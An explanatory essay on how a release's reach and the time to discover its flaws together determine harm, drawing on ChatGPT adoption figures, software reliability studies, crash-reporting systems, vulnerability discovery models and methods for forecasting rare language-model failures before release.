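# Deployment Reach and the Time Needed to Discover Failures

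## How fast a release reaches people and how long failures take to surface

Companies deliver most software, and nearly all AI models, over the internet, and a new version can reach hundreds of millions of people within days. Almost every release also contains faults that its makers missed. The number of people a fault affects before someone fixes it depends on how quickly the release spreads, how often the fault does harm, and how long people take to notice the harm and stop it, which varies enormously. OpenAI withdrew a faulty chatbot update within days in April 2025, while some security flaws have remained in widely used software for years.

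Reach is the number of people or uses a release affects at a given moment. Exposure is the total number of uses so far, so a service with constant reach still adds exposure every day. A latent flaw is a fault that was present at release and is still unknown to anyone able to fix it. A fault that an attacker has known about for a year is still latent if the software's maintainers don't know about it.

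### From release to repair

In the simplest case, a flaw's history has six events, in order: the release, the first harmful use, the first report, the point when someone able to act recognises the flaw, the arrival of a fix, and the point when that fix protects the affected users.

Time to discovery is the interval from a product's release to the recognition of a flaw, and it includes several waits. First, someone has to run into the flaw, which takes minutes if it appears in every conversation with a chatbot but may take months if it requires a rare combination of inputs. Then the person harmed has to notice and tell somebody. The reporting rate is the share of harmful uses that produce a report the developer receives and can interpret. It can be very low, since a person who gets a wrong answer and believes it has nothing to report. Finally, the developer's staff have to find the report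 among all the others and recognize that it describes a fault in the product. Some harms add a recognition delay, the time before the harm becomes visible or anyone can trace it to its cause, however many people it affects.

Response time is the time from discovering a failure until a fix, a block or a rollback to the previous version protects the affected users. When the software runs on the developer's own servers, as most chatbots do, the developer can write a fix and protect everyone on the same day. When it runs on other people's machines, each owner has to install the fix, so years can pass between writing the fix and protecting everyone.

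Some flaws don't follow this order. A researcher may find one early enough for the maker to fix it before it harms anyone. An attacker may instead find it first and exploit it secretly, causing repeated harm that nobody reports.

The arithmetic is simple as long as reach holds steady. Let *N* be the number of weekly users, *h* the chance that the flaw harms a given user in a given week, *D* the time to discovery and *R* the response time, both in weeks. Then:

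harmful uses before protection = *N* × *h* × (*D* + *R*)

In a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, a flaw that harms one user in a million each week causes 1,200 cases of harm a week. If discovery and response together take three days, the total is about 500 cases. If they take a year, it is more than 62,000. For a product that is still growing, *N* changes from week to week, so the total depends on the area under the curve of users over time. The shape of that curve differs between a new product, an update to an old one, and a component that other developers copy.

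### How quickly a new product gains users

A new product starts with no users, and ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, is the usual example of one that gained them quickly. OpenAI's *New economic analysis* reports that it reached 1 million users in five days and 100 million in two months. Both figures are less well supported than their frequent repetition suggests. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, traced the 1 million figure to a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but pointed out that Altman had a product to promote.

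The 100 million figure began as an outside estimate. Hu reported for Reuters in February 2023 that analysts at the bank UBS had relied on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, which showed about 13 million unique visitors a day in January. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought another number much more reliable, and quoted a press report in which two people with knowledge of the figures gave more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. OpenAI later used the higher figure, which lends it some support, but did so in a passage advertising ChatGPT as the fastest-adopted consumer technology in history. The true number may lie anywhere between the two. Even at the lower figure, a flaw present at launch could have reached tens of millions of people by the end of January.

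Later counts come mostly from OpenAI and cover weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. Altman announced 100 million in November 2023, according to Mezha's *OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT has 100 million users per week* (2023). TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports about 400 million by February 2025 and 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the count above 900 million on 27 February 2026.

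ChatGPT then reached a billion users, on a date that depends on what is counted. The market intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app alone had a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). On 31 July OpenAI announced more than a billion active users across all its products, including its programming tool Codex, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in August, and by late September it was reporting 1.2 billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The reported gain of about 200 million in under two months is twice the weekly audience ChatGPT built in its first year.

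OpenAI was still giving the figure of 1.2 billion users in early December 2026, but a user in this count is not necessarily one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. According to the footnote, the company counts logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and no reliable outside estimate of distinct people exists. The study put adoption at around 10% of the world's adults in July 2025.

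Most earlier mass products took years to reach this point. In the table below, the figures in days come from Korzekwa, who interpolated some of them. The figures in months come from The News in Data, except TikTok's nine months, which is from Hu.

| Product | Launch | Time to 100 million users | Time to 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | February 2004 | 1,608 days | 103 months |
| Twitter | July 2006 | 1,903 days | never |
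| Instagram | October 2010 | 854 days | 92 months |
| Pokémon GO | July 2016 | 27 days (downloads) | – |
| TikTok (outside China) | September 2017 | about 9 months | 49 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 61 days (outside estimate) | 44 months (weekly users) |

Journalists differ on some of these figures. AFP says Facebook took six years to reach its first billion users, which fits only if you count from 2006, when the site opened to the general public, rather than 2004, when it served Harvard students. Pokémon GO reached 100 million users in less than half the time ChatGPT took, and Meta's Threads did so in less than a week in July 2023, although Mezha adds that Threads had fallen to just under 100 million monthly users by October.

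Slow growth gave the makers of older products some time to fix flaws before they reached many people. According to Korzekwa's table, Facebook took 331 days to reach its first million users, while ChatGPT took about five days. A flaw that stayed in the first version of Facebook for eleven months could have affected roughly as many people as one that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT's first week.

### Updates and copied components

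An update to an existing product needs no adoption period, because the developer can release it to all or some of the product's current users on the first day. In December 2024, OpenAI opened web search in ChatGPT to every logged-in free user. Fortune (2024) quoted Adam Fry, who led the product, as saying it was rolling out to "hundreds of millions of users, starting today."

A flaw that OpenAI found and repaired within five days of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would have reached about a million people. In an update released to everyone in late 2026, a flaw that lasted five days would reach most of the 1.2 billion weekly users. Records for speed of adoption therefore describe the risk only at a product's first release, because each later version starts with the users the product already has.

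A company can also put a new product inside existing ones to reach the people who already use them. Meta AI, an assistant built into apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, had a billion monthly users after 20 months, by Meta's own count. Google's Gemini, which comes with Android phones, took about 41 months to reach a billion, by Google's count. Such counts need care because each company decides who qualifies as a user of a feature inside a larger app. The News in Data compares Google's figure of 900 million for Gemini in May 2026 with Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million for the same month.

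A repair can reach everyone as fast as the bad update did, because it can go through the same channel. For a centrally hosted product, response time can be very short, in which case most of the harm depends on how long the flaw goes unrecognised.

Components are harder to repair because thousands of developers separately copy them into their own products, and the original maker has no list of who has them. The best-known case is Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record events, whose maintainers disclosed a serious security flaw in December 2021. Google (2021) found that 35,863 packages in Maven Central, a large public store of Java code, depended on the flawed library. Most of them used Log4j only through another package, so they had to wait for that package's maintainers to act first. For this reason, more than 80% of the affected packages had no direct way to update, according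 to Dark Reading's *The Log4j flaw will take years to be fully addressed*, and Google's team thought the full repair could take years.

AI models can spread in the same way. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run a copy, modify it, or build it into a product. AFP noted in July 2026 that many businesses were turning to open-source models, particularly Chinese ones, to keep costs down. If the developer later learns of a flaw, it can publish corrected weights, but it cannot replace the copies already in use. Reports of failures also don't reliably reach the developer, because a customer who gets a harmful answer from a shop's chatbot will complain to the shop, if to anyone, and may not know whose model produced it.

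### How failures come to light

A larger audience gives more people the chance to notice a flaw, but it does not necessarily produce more reports, because people still have to speak up. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) studied the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit and found that the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. Of the 89,346 people in the data who posted, at least half did so only once, and first-time posters wrote around half of each day's posts. Forum posts are a loose stand-in for failure reports, since people also post jokes and questions, so the study only hints that public complaints may not grow in step with a product's audience.

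How much a large audience helps uncover a failure depends mainly on the kind of failure. Ordinary users can recognize some failures without any training, such as a program crashing or a chatbot starting to flatter everyone who talks to it. A large audience helps developers find these failures because someone is likely to encounter the problem early and complain.

Other failures are found only when someone looks for them. A vulnerability usually has no effect in normal operation, so a program that contains one may work perfectly for millions of people every day. Similarly, few people discover most jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, through ordinary use. One skilled researcher may find more of these flaws in a week than a thousand additional ordinary users would. How much harm a flaw causes then depends greatly on whether a researcher or an attacker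 finds it first.

The boundary between these two groups depends partly on who sees the output. A doctor may spot a false statement about a drug at once, while a patient who asked because they did not know the answer will miss it. The more users rely on a product for things they cannot check, the more of its failures will take a deliberate search to find.

Other failures become visible only with time. The damage may build up over months of uses that each look harmless, or it may happen at once but have consequences that nobody can connect to their cause until much later. In these cases, discovery takes at least as long as the recognition delay, and a larger audience cannot shorten it. If a harm takes six months to show, an update released to everyone will expose everyone for six months.

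Exposure may grow over that period even if the number of users doesn't. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A trial that followed new users for their first month would miss the heavier use and the later tasks, even if it recruited ten times as many users.

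## How the number of users affects the time to discovery

A service used a billion times a day has as many chances to expose a flaw in one day as a service used a million times a day has in nearly three years. Flaws should therefore come to light much sooner in the larger service, and many do. A small model can clarify the separate question of whether the larger service also does less harm before a fix arrives.

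### A simple model

This model is illustrative, and its inputs are round numbers, not measurements of any product. Suppose people use a product *N* times a day, and a latent flaw does harm with probability *p* on each use. The flaw then causes *pN* harmful uses a day. If the reporting rate is *r*, the developer receives *rpN* usable reports a day. Staff rarely act on a single complaint, which may be a mistake or a joke, so suppose they recognise the flaw after *k* reports. Collecting *k* reports takes *k*/(*rpN*) days.

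Any recognition delay comes on top of the wait for reports. From here on, *D* stands for that delay alone and not for the whole time to discovery:

time to discovery ≈ *D* + *k*/(*rpN*) days

With a response time of *L* days, the total is again the daily harm multiplied by the number of days before protection:

total harmful uses ≈ *pN* × (*D* + *k*/(*rpN*) + *L*) = *k*/*r* + *pN*(*D* + *L*)

The first term, *k*/*r*, contains neither *N* nor *p*. If one harmful use in 1,000 produces a report and staff need 50 reports, about 50,000 harmful uses will happen before they have enough, whether that takes a week or ten years. A rarer flaw takes longer to find but does the same amount of harm in the meantime. The second term is proportional to reach.

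Now let *p* be 1 in 100,000, with *r* at 1 in 1,000, *k* at 50 and *L* at 3 days.

| Uses a day | Recognition delay | Time to discovery | Total harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | none | 5,000 days | about 50,000 |
| 1 billion | none | 5 days | 80,000 |
| 1 million | 90 days | 5,090 days | about 51,000 |
| 1 billion | 90 days | 95 days | 980,000 |

Greater reach shortens the wait for reports, but it multiplies the harm done during any delay of fixed length. Without a recognition delay, the larger service finds the flaw in five days and the smaller one in almost fourteen years. The larger service does only 60% more harm in total, even though it has a thousand times as many uses. With a recognition delay of 90 days, the larger service still finds the flaw much sooner, but it does about nineteen times as much harm as the smaller one.

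The two terms are equal when *N* = *k*/(*rp*(*D* + *L*)). This happens at about 1.7 billion uses a day if the only fixed delay is the three-day response, and at about 54 million if there is also a 90-day recognition delay. With that recognition delay, better reporting achieves little for services above 54 million uses a day. For example, if the developer of a service with a billion uses a day makes reporting ten times as likely, the total falls from 80,000 to 35,000 without a recognition delay, but only from 980,000 to 935,000 with a 90-day delay.

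These times are averages, and actual waits vary because reports arrive at random. If reports arrive independently, the wait for 50 of them typically varies by about 14% either way. The wait is much less predictable for a developer willing to act on the first report. At a million uses a day, the first report should take 100 days on average, but there is a 37% chance that none will have arrived by then.

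### Growth during the delay

The formulas use a constant *N*, but a new product can gain many users during the delay. Suppose a product grows from 1 million to 100 million users in 55 days, roughly the pace of ChatGPT's first two months according to the higher outside estimate. If it grows by the same percentage each day, its audience doubles about every eight days. After 30 days, it has about twelve times its initial number of users, since 100^(30/55) ≈ 12.

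Exposure over those 30 days is about 4.5 times what it would have been without growth, and more than half of it falls in the last eight or nine days. Cutting the delay from 30 days to 22 would therefore prevent slightly more than half of the harm, compared with about a quarter for a product with a constant number of users.

### Faults that almost never appear

Many real faults are far rarer than a harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The classic evidence is Adams's 1984 study of problem reports from large IBM computer systems. IBM charged its customers by machine usage, so Adams could calculate how often each fault appeared per month of running. Such data are still scarce. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion from September 2020, says that most collections of faults include no measure of use.

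Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reprints Adams's table for nine IBM products. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average running time before each one appeared. The first two columns below give the classes and the share of the first product's faults in each. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that all machines run the same way.

| Average running time before the fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures | Expected wait across 10,000 machines |
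|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% | 6 months |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% | 58 days |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% | 18 days |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% | 6 days |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% | 44 hours |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% | 14 hours |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% | 4 hours |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% | 1.4 hours |

The two most active classes contain under 2% of the faults but cause about two-thirds of the failures, while the rarest class contains a third of the faults and causes less than 1% of the failures. The other eight products are similar, with between 31% and 34% of their faults in the rarest class.

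A customer with one machine could reasonably ignore a fault that appears once in 5,000 years. A maker with a million machines in use would see the same fault about 200 times a year. Those failures matter far more if the fault corrupts a medical record than if it closes a window without warning. Because the model counts every harmful use equally, minor and serious harms need separate values of *p*.

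### Why reliability improves slowly

Engineers have tried since the 1970s to predict how many faults remain in a program from the rate at which they have found faults so far. They call the formulas for this reliability growth models. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, proposed one of the most influential:

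*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

Here *m*(*t*) is the expected number of faults found by time *t*, *a* is the number that unlimited testing would find, and *b* is the rate at which testing finds each one. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the pace of discovery is proportional to the number of faults left. Testing finds half the faults by time 0.69/*b*, half of the remainder in the next interval of the same length, and so on. Goel and Okumoto applied the model to failure records from real software and compared the result with an earlier analysis.

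Adams's data contradict the model's first assumption, that all faults cause failures at the same rate. The rates of the most and least active classes differ by a factor of about 3,000. If the model were right, a thousand times as many users would make the whole curve run a thousand times faster, and a large audience would quickly clear out a product's faults. Instead, users find the active faults first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood points out that debugging then slows for two reasons: failures become less frequent, so there is less to learn from, and each repair removes a fault that causes failures less often than the one before.

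One of Littlewood's examples is a military-style command and control system. By its 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 seconds, and the expected time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 seconds, and the expected time to the next failure had risen to 1,054 seconds. The expected time had grown less than fourfold while the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold.

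Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, set out to explain why large systems improve so slowly. A single fault that makes a test fail with probability *E* survives *t* tests with probability e^(−*Et*), which falls off fast. For a large system with many faults, however, the chance that the next test fails falls only as

*c*/*t*

where *c* is a constant that depends on the software's initial quality and on how much of its behaviour the tests cover. (Their own letter for it is *k*, which in the model above already means the number of reports.)

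Reliability must improve at least as fast as some rule of this form if developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. The number of failures after *t* tests then equals the number of faults fixed, which can't exceed the initial number of faults. Because the failure rate has been falling throughout, the number of failures is also at least *t* times the current rate. The current rate is therefore at most the initial number of faults divided by *t*.

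Showing that large systems stay close to this worst case is harder, and Brady and colleagues use methods from thermodynamics to do it. The intuition is that after *t* tests, a fault of rate *E* contributes *E* × e^(−*Et*) to the expected failure rate, which is largest when *E* = 1/*t*. Testing has probably already removed faults with much higher rates, and those with much lower rates hardly matter yet. If a system has faults of every rate, from frequent to extremely rare, there are always some with a rate of about 1/*t*. Adams's data fit this fairly well. The less active faults follow the predicted distribution, while the number of more active ones falls off somewhat more steeply.

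Brady and colleagues conclude from this that software that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, a rule other engineers had already reached by experience. Users supply much of that testing. After *t* days at *N* uses a day, a product has been used *Nt* times, so the chance that the next use fails is *c*/(*Nt*). Multiplying by *N* uses a day gives *c*/*t* failures a day across all users, which doesn't depend on *N*. Each use of a more heavily used product is less likely to fail, but its users as a group run into new faults at the same daily rate as the users of a less heavily used one. This holds only if one failure is enough to prompt a repair, whereas the worked example requires 50,000.

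### When users resemble one another

People tend to do the same things with a product, so a billion uses reveal less than a billion independent tests would. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience in software development that a debugging team soon finds few new bugs. When the team hands the program to someone else, the new tester often finds several important bugs quite quickly, because the first team had tested one part of the program's behaviour thoroughly and the rest hardly at all.

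Groups of users differ in the same way. Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) notes that users trigger faults through the functions they run and the input they type, and that some functions get very little use. Shape of Code also describes an experiment on generated programs in which changing the random seed altered the number of faults found by 10–20%, while changing the pattern of inputs had a significantly larger effect.

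In the model, *p* is an average over all users. If a flaw harms only people who write in one language, and they account for one use in a thousand, then *p* is a thousand times the average for them and zero for everyone else. A company could add a hundred million English speakers without discovering the flaw any sooner, but could learn of it within days of opening the product in a country where people write in the affected language.

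The average also changes over time. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) tracked the faults that customers encountered in a large operating system during the two years after its release. The mix of triggers, the conditions that turn a dormant fault into a failure, changed over that period. A first month with few failures is therefore weak evidence about the second year, even if the number of users stays the same.

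### When reports don't add up

The best-documented reporting system for consumer software is Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft began in 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes its first ten years, during which it grew to run on about a billion computers. When a program crashes, the system asks the user for permission to send a report, then groups reports that probably share a cause. As in the model, programmers hear about an unresolved bug only after enough reports have arrived.

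The value of *k* isn't fixed, though. Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, explains in Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) that no set number of reports triggers action. Action depends on the nature of the failure, whether its rate has changed, and how that rate compares with the rates of other failures. Comparing rates weakens the advantage of a large audience. A thousand times as many users produce a thousand times as many reports of every bug, so the bug that ranked 500th still ranks 500th. If staff have time only for the top 20, *k* rises in proportion to *N*, so the time to discovery stays the same and the harm done before discovery grows with reach.

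The reporting rate per user, *r*, may fall as the number of users, *N*, grows. If complaints to a developer behaved like posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which did not increase with its subscribers, *rN* would stay constant and adding users would not shorten the time to discovery.

Errors in sorting reports can also hide a flaw completely. Chen describes what Microsoft's engineers call bucket spray, in which the software labels each report with something that keeps changing, such as the time of day. A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day then looks like tens of thousands of separate problems that each occurred once, and none of them reaches the threshold. The opposite mistake is to put many different failures under one label, so that a new flaw goes unnoticed among reports of old ones.

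The number of reports can also mislead. In February 2007, malicious software called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop. According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, reports rose from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, but they came from relatively few computers, one of which sent 27,000. The *k* reports in the model count as *k* pieces of evidence only if they come from different people.

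Programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in trial versions of Windows Vista and that their earlier searches with automated tools had missed. Bugs it reported were also 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to get fixed as those that people reported, because the automatic reports recorded the state of the program at the moment it failed, while people could describe only what they saw. A computer can detect a crash by itself, but it has no comparable way to detect that a chatbot gave someone false information, so *r* still depends on people for failures of that kind.

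### When ordinary problems hide the signal

The model assumes that staff can tell which reports come from the flaw, but often they can't, because people make similar complaints for other reasons. Suppose the flaw in the worked example makes a product give bad advice, and users already send one complaint about bad advice per million uses. The flaw adds one more per hundred million uses, so such complaints rise by 1%.

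To rule out chance, staff might wait until the rise in complaints is five times the typical random variation (five standard deviations). That takes 250 billion uses. By then they have received about 250,000 ordinary complaints, typically give or take 500, and another 2,500 caused by the flaw. At a billion uses a day, discovery takes 250 days instead of five, and 2.5 million harmful uses happen before discovery instead of 50,000.

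In general, if ordinary complaints arrive at a rate of *β* per use and staff wait for a rise of *z* standard deviations, the exposure they need is

*z*²*β*/(*rp*)²

Halving *p* now quadruples the wait. It also doubles the harm done before discovery, whereas in the simple model a rarer flaw did no more harm than a common one. More users still shorten the wait, but only if the ordinary rate is perfectly steady. A seasonal rise of 1% in complaints would look exactly like the flaw, however many users the product had.

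Comparing groups of users can get around this. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes a wave of crashes that appeared to come from a part of Windows. Of the affected computers, 96% ran the same driver from another company, compared with a far smaller share of all reporting computers. The driver's maker investigated and found a bug that corrupted memory. The total number of crashes could not have identified the driver. Microsoft could make the comparison because it had recorded what else was running on each machine.

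### When people search on purpose

For most security vulnerabilities, *p* is close to zero until somebody goes looking. The number of users then matters mainly because it attracts searchers. In 2005 Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, argued that both attackers and professional researchers gain more from finding a flaw in popular software, so the effort they put in should rise and fall with its share of the market. Their model is

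*dΩ*/*dt* = *AΩ*(*B* − *Ω*)

where *Ω* is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, *B* is the number that people will eventually find, and *A* is a constant fitted to the data. Discovery starts slowly while few people use the product, speeds up as it becomes popular, and slows again when the remaining flaws run low and users move to its successor. The result is an S-shaped curve.

Alhazmi and Malaiya compared this logistic model with four others on the published vulnerabilities of three operating systems. In the table, "fits" means the model passed a standard statistical test, and "best" means it also had the best score on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Letters other than *t* and *B* are constants fitted separately for each model, and *B* has the meaning above only in the last row.

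| Model | Vulnerabilities found by time *t* | Windows 95 | Red Hat Linux 6.2 | Windows XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in Goel and Okumoto's model | *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) | fails | fits | fits |
| Thermodynamic, from the *c*/*t* rule | *c* ln(*Ct*) | fails | fails | fails |
| Linear change in the discovery rate | *Bt*²/2 + *Kt* | fails | fits | best |
| Logarithmic | *β*₀ ln(1 + *β*₁*t*) | fails | fits | fits |
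| Logistic | *B*/(*BC*e^(−*ABt*) + 1) | best | best | fits |

The *c*/*t* rule fitted none of the three, but this is weak evidence against it because the comparison used calendar time. The rule is about the amount of testing, which months measure poorly when the number of people searching keeps changing.

A second model replaces time with use. As described in Malaiya's lecture slides, *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, it multiplies the number of internet users in each month by the product's market share, then adds up the months to get a total in user-months. It applies the exponential formula to that total. Fitted to Windows 98, the model implies that people had found half of the eventual vulnerabilities after about 1.4 billion user-months. For Windows NT 4.0, it took about 230 million, a sixth as many. NT 4.0 ran many business servers, which may have made it a more rewarding target, so even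 in this model the number of users explains only part of how quickly people found vulnerabilities.

These fits describe the past much better than they predict the future. The logistic curve for Windows XP implied that people would eventually find about 108 vulnerabilities, but Malaiya's later slides list 728 known ones. For Windows 98, the usage model gave a total of 37, and the slides list 84. Some of the gap may come from differences in how databases count, and some from people continuing to search code that newer versions of Windows shared with the old ones. A curve may also level off because people have stopped looking, even if many flaws remain.

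Deliberate search can also find failures without help from users. In fuzzing, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) ran two fuzzing tools for three days each, on 30 processors, against programs from the Ubuntu version of Linux. The tools found 4,908 bugs in 675 programs, and the count was still rising at the end. Not all of these bugs would be useful to an attacker, but anyone with a modest budget could have run the same search.

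More computing power does more to speed up the discovery of the same bugs than to reveal additional ones. *UltraFuzz* (2020) cites a rule that Böhme and a co-author derived from experiments. Under this rule, finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but a linear increase in the number of bugs found in the same time takes an exponential increase in machines. The *c*/*t* rule also implies the second part, because it predicts that each tenfold increase in testing reveals about the same number of new faults. *UltraFuzz* disputes the first part, reporting that well-coordinated machines can speed up a search by a factor greater than the number of machines.

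When an attacker is the first to find a flaw, the probability of harm, *p*, rises sharply because the attacker supplies the harmful input every time. The reporting rate, *r*, depends on how noticeable the attack is. If it locks people's files and demands payment, victims report it quickly and the flaw is discovered. If the attacker quietly copies data, *r* is close to zero, and *k*/*r*, the harm done while waiting for reports, has no practical upper limit at any number of users.

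## What tests before release can predict

A flaw found before release can be fixed before it harms users. But testers can try only a small share of the uses a product will get. A failure too rare for them to run into can still happen thousands of times a day once the product is popular.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot *n* prompts and sees no failures. If each prompt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

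(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 test prompts produce no failures, the statistical "rule of three" says that the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean three million failures a day.

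| Prompts tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero. Still, the flaw in the earlier example, which does harm once in 100,000 uses, has only a 1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-prompt test. In a service with a billion daily uses, it would do harm 10,000 times a day. The rule also holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

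Aircraft engineers faced this limit long before chatbots existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. The equipment is so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

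Butler and Finelli also checked whether reliability growth models could shorten the testing. They took failure data from an experimental program, fitted a curve to the failure rate after each repair, and extended the curve to the required failure rate. To reach that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

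Chatbots are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. The computers that answer a billion prompts a day could in principle answer three billion test prompts in three days. Getting three billion prompts that resemble future use, and judging the replies, is much harder.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards useful information about how close a chatbot came to failing. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request at first and comply on the fiftieth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test.

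They begin with the elicitation probability of each query, which is the chance that the model responds to that query with a particular unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many replies, or more cheaply by calculating the probability that the model gives to one specific harmful sentence. Writing *p* for this probability, they convert it into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero. The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, the line is

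log(1/*n*) = *aψ*(*n*) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives a forecast for the most dangerous query in a larger deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability *p* is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and those ranked between them fall on the straight line joining the two. Moving from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% raises *p* from 10^(−6) to 10^(−4), which shrinks the exponent by a third. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by another third. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries should then elicit the failure about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

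The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values in many kinds of random data tend towards one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect this pattern in language models, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts worked.

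To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Forecasts made from 900 queries were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability among 90,000 queries in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

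The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of a line to the most extreme ones.

A model can also fail even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one such reply is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and again did better than the baseline.

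All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when people searching for jailbreaks adapt their prompts to the model, or when ordinary users find new uses for a product. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while a billion uses is six orders of magnitude beyond 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend that far, but checking this would have required generating millions or billions of queries. A developer also has to specify a behaviour before forecasting it, so the method can't predict failures that nobody has thought of.

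Even when developers know a rare behaviour will occur, they may struggle to get examples to study. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion replies from a small language model and compared ways of producing realistic examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. Instructing the model to misbehave took little effort but gave examples unlike natural ones. Training it on genuine examples worked better, but someone first had to find those examples among ordinary replies. No method they tried produced realistic examples with little effort.

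### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this in five steps:

1. Researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
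2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds, fix the instructions for an AI grader, and count how often each kind appears. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecasts.

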